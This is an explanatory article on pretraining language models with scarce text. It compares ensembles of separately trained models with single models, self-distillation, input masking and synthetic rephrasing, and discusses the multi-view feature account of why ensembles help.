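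The main comparison used a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 256 epochs in total. Eight independent models, trained for 32 epochs each, had a combined loss of 3.048. Two q0 runs of 64 cycles each, averaged over 128 snapshots, reached 3.003. This advantage does not depend on the larger ensemble, since q0 with eight snapshots matched the baseline after about 67 epochs. Scaling up to five runs and 960 epochs lowered the loss only slightly further, to 2.987.

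Without the teacher in step 3, the loss was 3.028, so the teacher accounts for over half of the improvement. It made successive snapshots more alike, which reduced the gain from averaging them, but the improvement in each snapshot outweighed that reduction.

Independent ensembles did badly when there were few training epochs. With four epochs in total, one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while two models trained for two epochs each reached 3.501 and four trained for one epoch each reached 3.687. After one pass over scarce text, a model is still underfitted, and averaging cannot correct that. Training normally for three epochs and saving four snapshots during the last epoch gave the lowest loss, 3.326.

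The factor of ten in Q Labs' March result compares its ensemble with nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. The eight independent models match nanochat trained on 1 billion tokens, and q0's 128 snapshots match it trained on about 1.2 billion. Averaging accounts for only part of this gain. The single model trained for four epochs reaches 3.365, about the same as nanochat's 3.367 with 400 million tokens, so better architecture, stronger regularisation and repeated text together account for a factor of about four.

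### Self-distillation, masked inputs and rephrased text

Self-distillation, which uses a teacher the same size as the student, is one of several remedies that improve a single model without an ensemble. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* compared it with ordinary regularisation at eight levels of data scarcity and found that it beat both weight decay and averaging the weights over training when there was less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues' self-distilled model reached 3.43 with a better mixture of real and generated text, matching their estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

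A second remedy is to corrupt the input. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes the usual practice of hiding or replacing some input tokens during training while keeping the original next token as the target. This makes the model less able to rely on having memorised an exact passage. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a loss on masked text to the ordinary loss. They estimate that, on top of strong weight decay, this is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text.

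The third remedy generates new training text from existing documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each document in the style of an encyclopedia article. With 32 versions of each document, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this multiple to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts raised it to 1.80.

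The rewriting model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which had trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from outside knowledge, which an ensemble trained only on the scarce text would lack. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the gain, partly because a student five times larger gained more from the same generated text, even though it was closer to the rewriting model in ability.

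A good way to test whether a remedy does something that averaging does not is to check whether it still helps an ensemble. Self-distillation did not help ensembles in the 2026 experiments, where the estimated limit was 3.32 for ensembles of self-distilled models and 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary ones. Rephrased text did help, with all three versions lowering the limit by at least 0.12.

An ensemble of five large models is worth about 1.8 times as much text as a single large model with the same tuned weight decay (3.75 divided by 2.09). This gain is similar to the best result for rephrased text, although the models differ in size.

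### Scale and running costs

All these experiments are small. The largest training text has 1.6 billion tokens, while leading commercial models train on trillions. Kim and colleagues fitted curves that suggest the benefit stays constant as the text grows, but they call that analysis preliminary.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues started from a larger model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which averaged 24.3% on three mathematics tests. They continued its training on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained for four epochs scored 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight scored 40.6%. A single pass over the full 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%. That baseline used a larger batch size, and reducing the batch size had raised the score by about four points on the four-billion-token text, so the comparison gives the ensemble an advantage.

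Q0's best results require 128 passes through a 1.8-billion-parameter model for every token. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that even smaller ensembles are too slow for many uses. They propose distilling the snapshots into one model but have not tested this.

### Why one large model did not catch up

These results conflict with the theorems on random-feature models, in which one large model with the best weight penalty does at least as well as several smaller ones with the same total size. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for every size. The way of counting parameters might explain the results for the image classifiers of 2020, but it can't explain these, because here a single model's excess loss fell almost as fast as $1/N$. The two kinds of model differ at unlimited size, where averaging random-feature models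 gives no improvement, but averaging language models lowers the loss from 3.43 to 3.17 in Kim and colleagues' extrapolation.

One explanation for why ensembles help comes from a 2023 paper by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Data have a multi-view structure if any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, but the best predictions need all of them. A single network tends to learn only one feature, because once that feature fits most of the training data, little gradient remains to teach the others. The network can memorise the remaining examples. Separately trained networks happen to learn different features, so averaging their predictions uses them all.

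Suppose 80% of examples have both of two features, 10% have only the first and 10% have only the second. A network that learned one feature can classify 90% of new examples and has to guess on the rest. If each network picks its feature at random, the chance that all five members of an ensemble picked the same one is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. A random-feature model cannot learn one feature instead of the other in this way, because its features are fixed before training and a larger model just has more of them.

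The strongest evidence for this account comes from training the members together. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ten networks trained jointly, with one loss on their combined output, barely improved on a single network. In Kim and colleagues' early experiments with language models, ten jointly trained models had a loss only 0.02 below that of one. The parameters and the averaging were the same as in an ensemble, so an ensemble's benefit must come from training its members separately. The account also explains why self-distillation helps a single model but not an ensemble. The student learns its teacher's feature as well as its own, which makes it equivalent to an ensemble of two.

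These studies did not identify the features that different language models learned, and some results fit the different-features explanation less well. In the mathematics experiment, averaging the weights of the eight models into one network scored 41.3%, slightly more than averaging their predictions. Weight averaging would probably fail for models that had learned different features, and it did fail for models pretrained separately from scratch, whose averaged weights scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tests. The eight mathematics models all started from the same pretrained weights, so their gain probably came from cancelling the random errors of training, as in the older theory.
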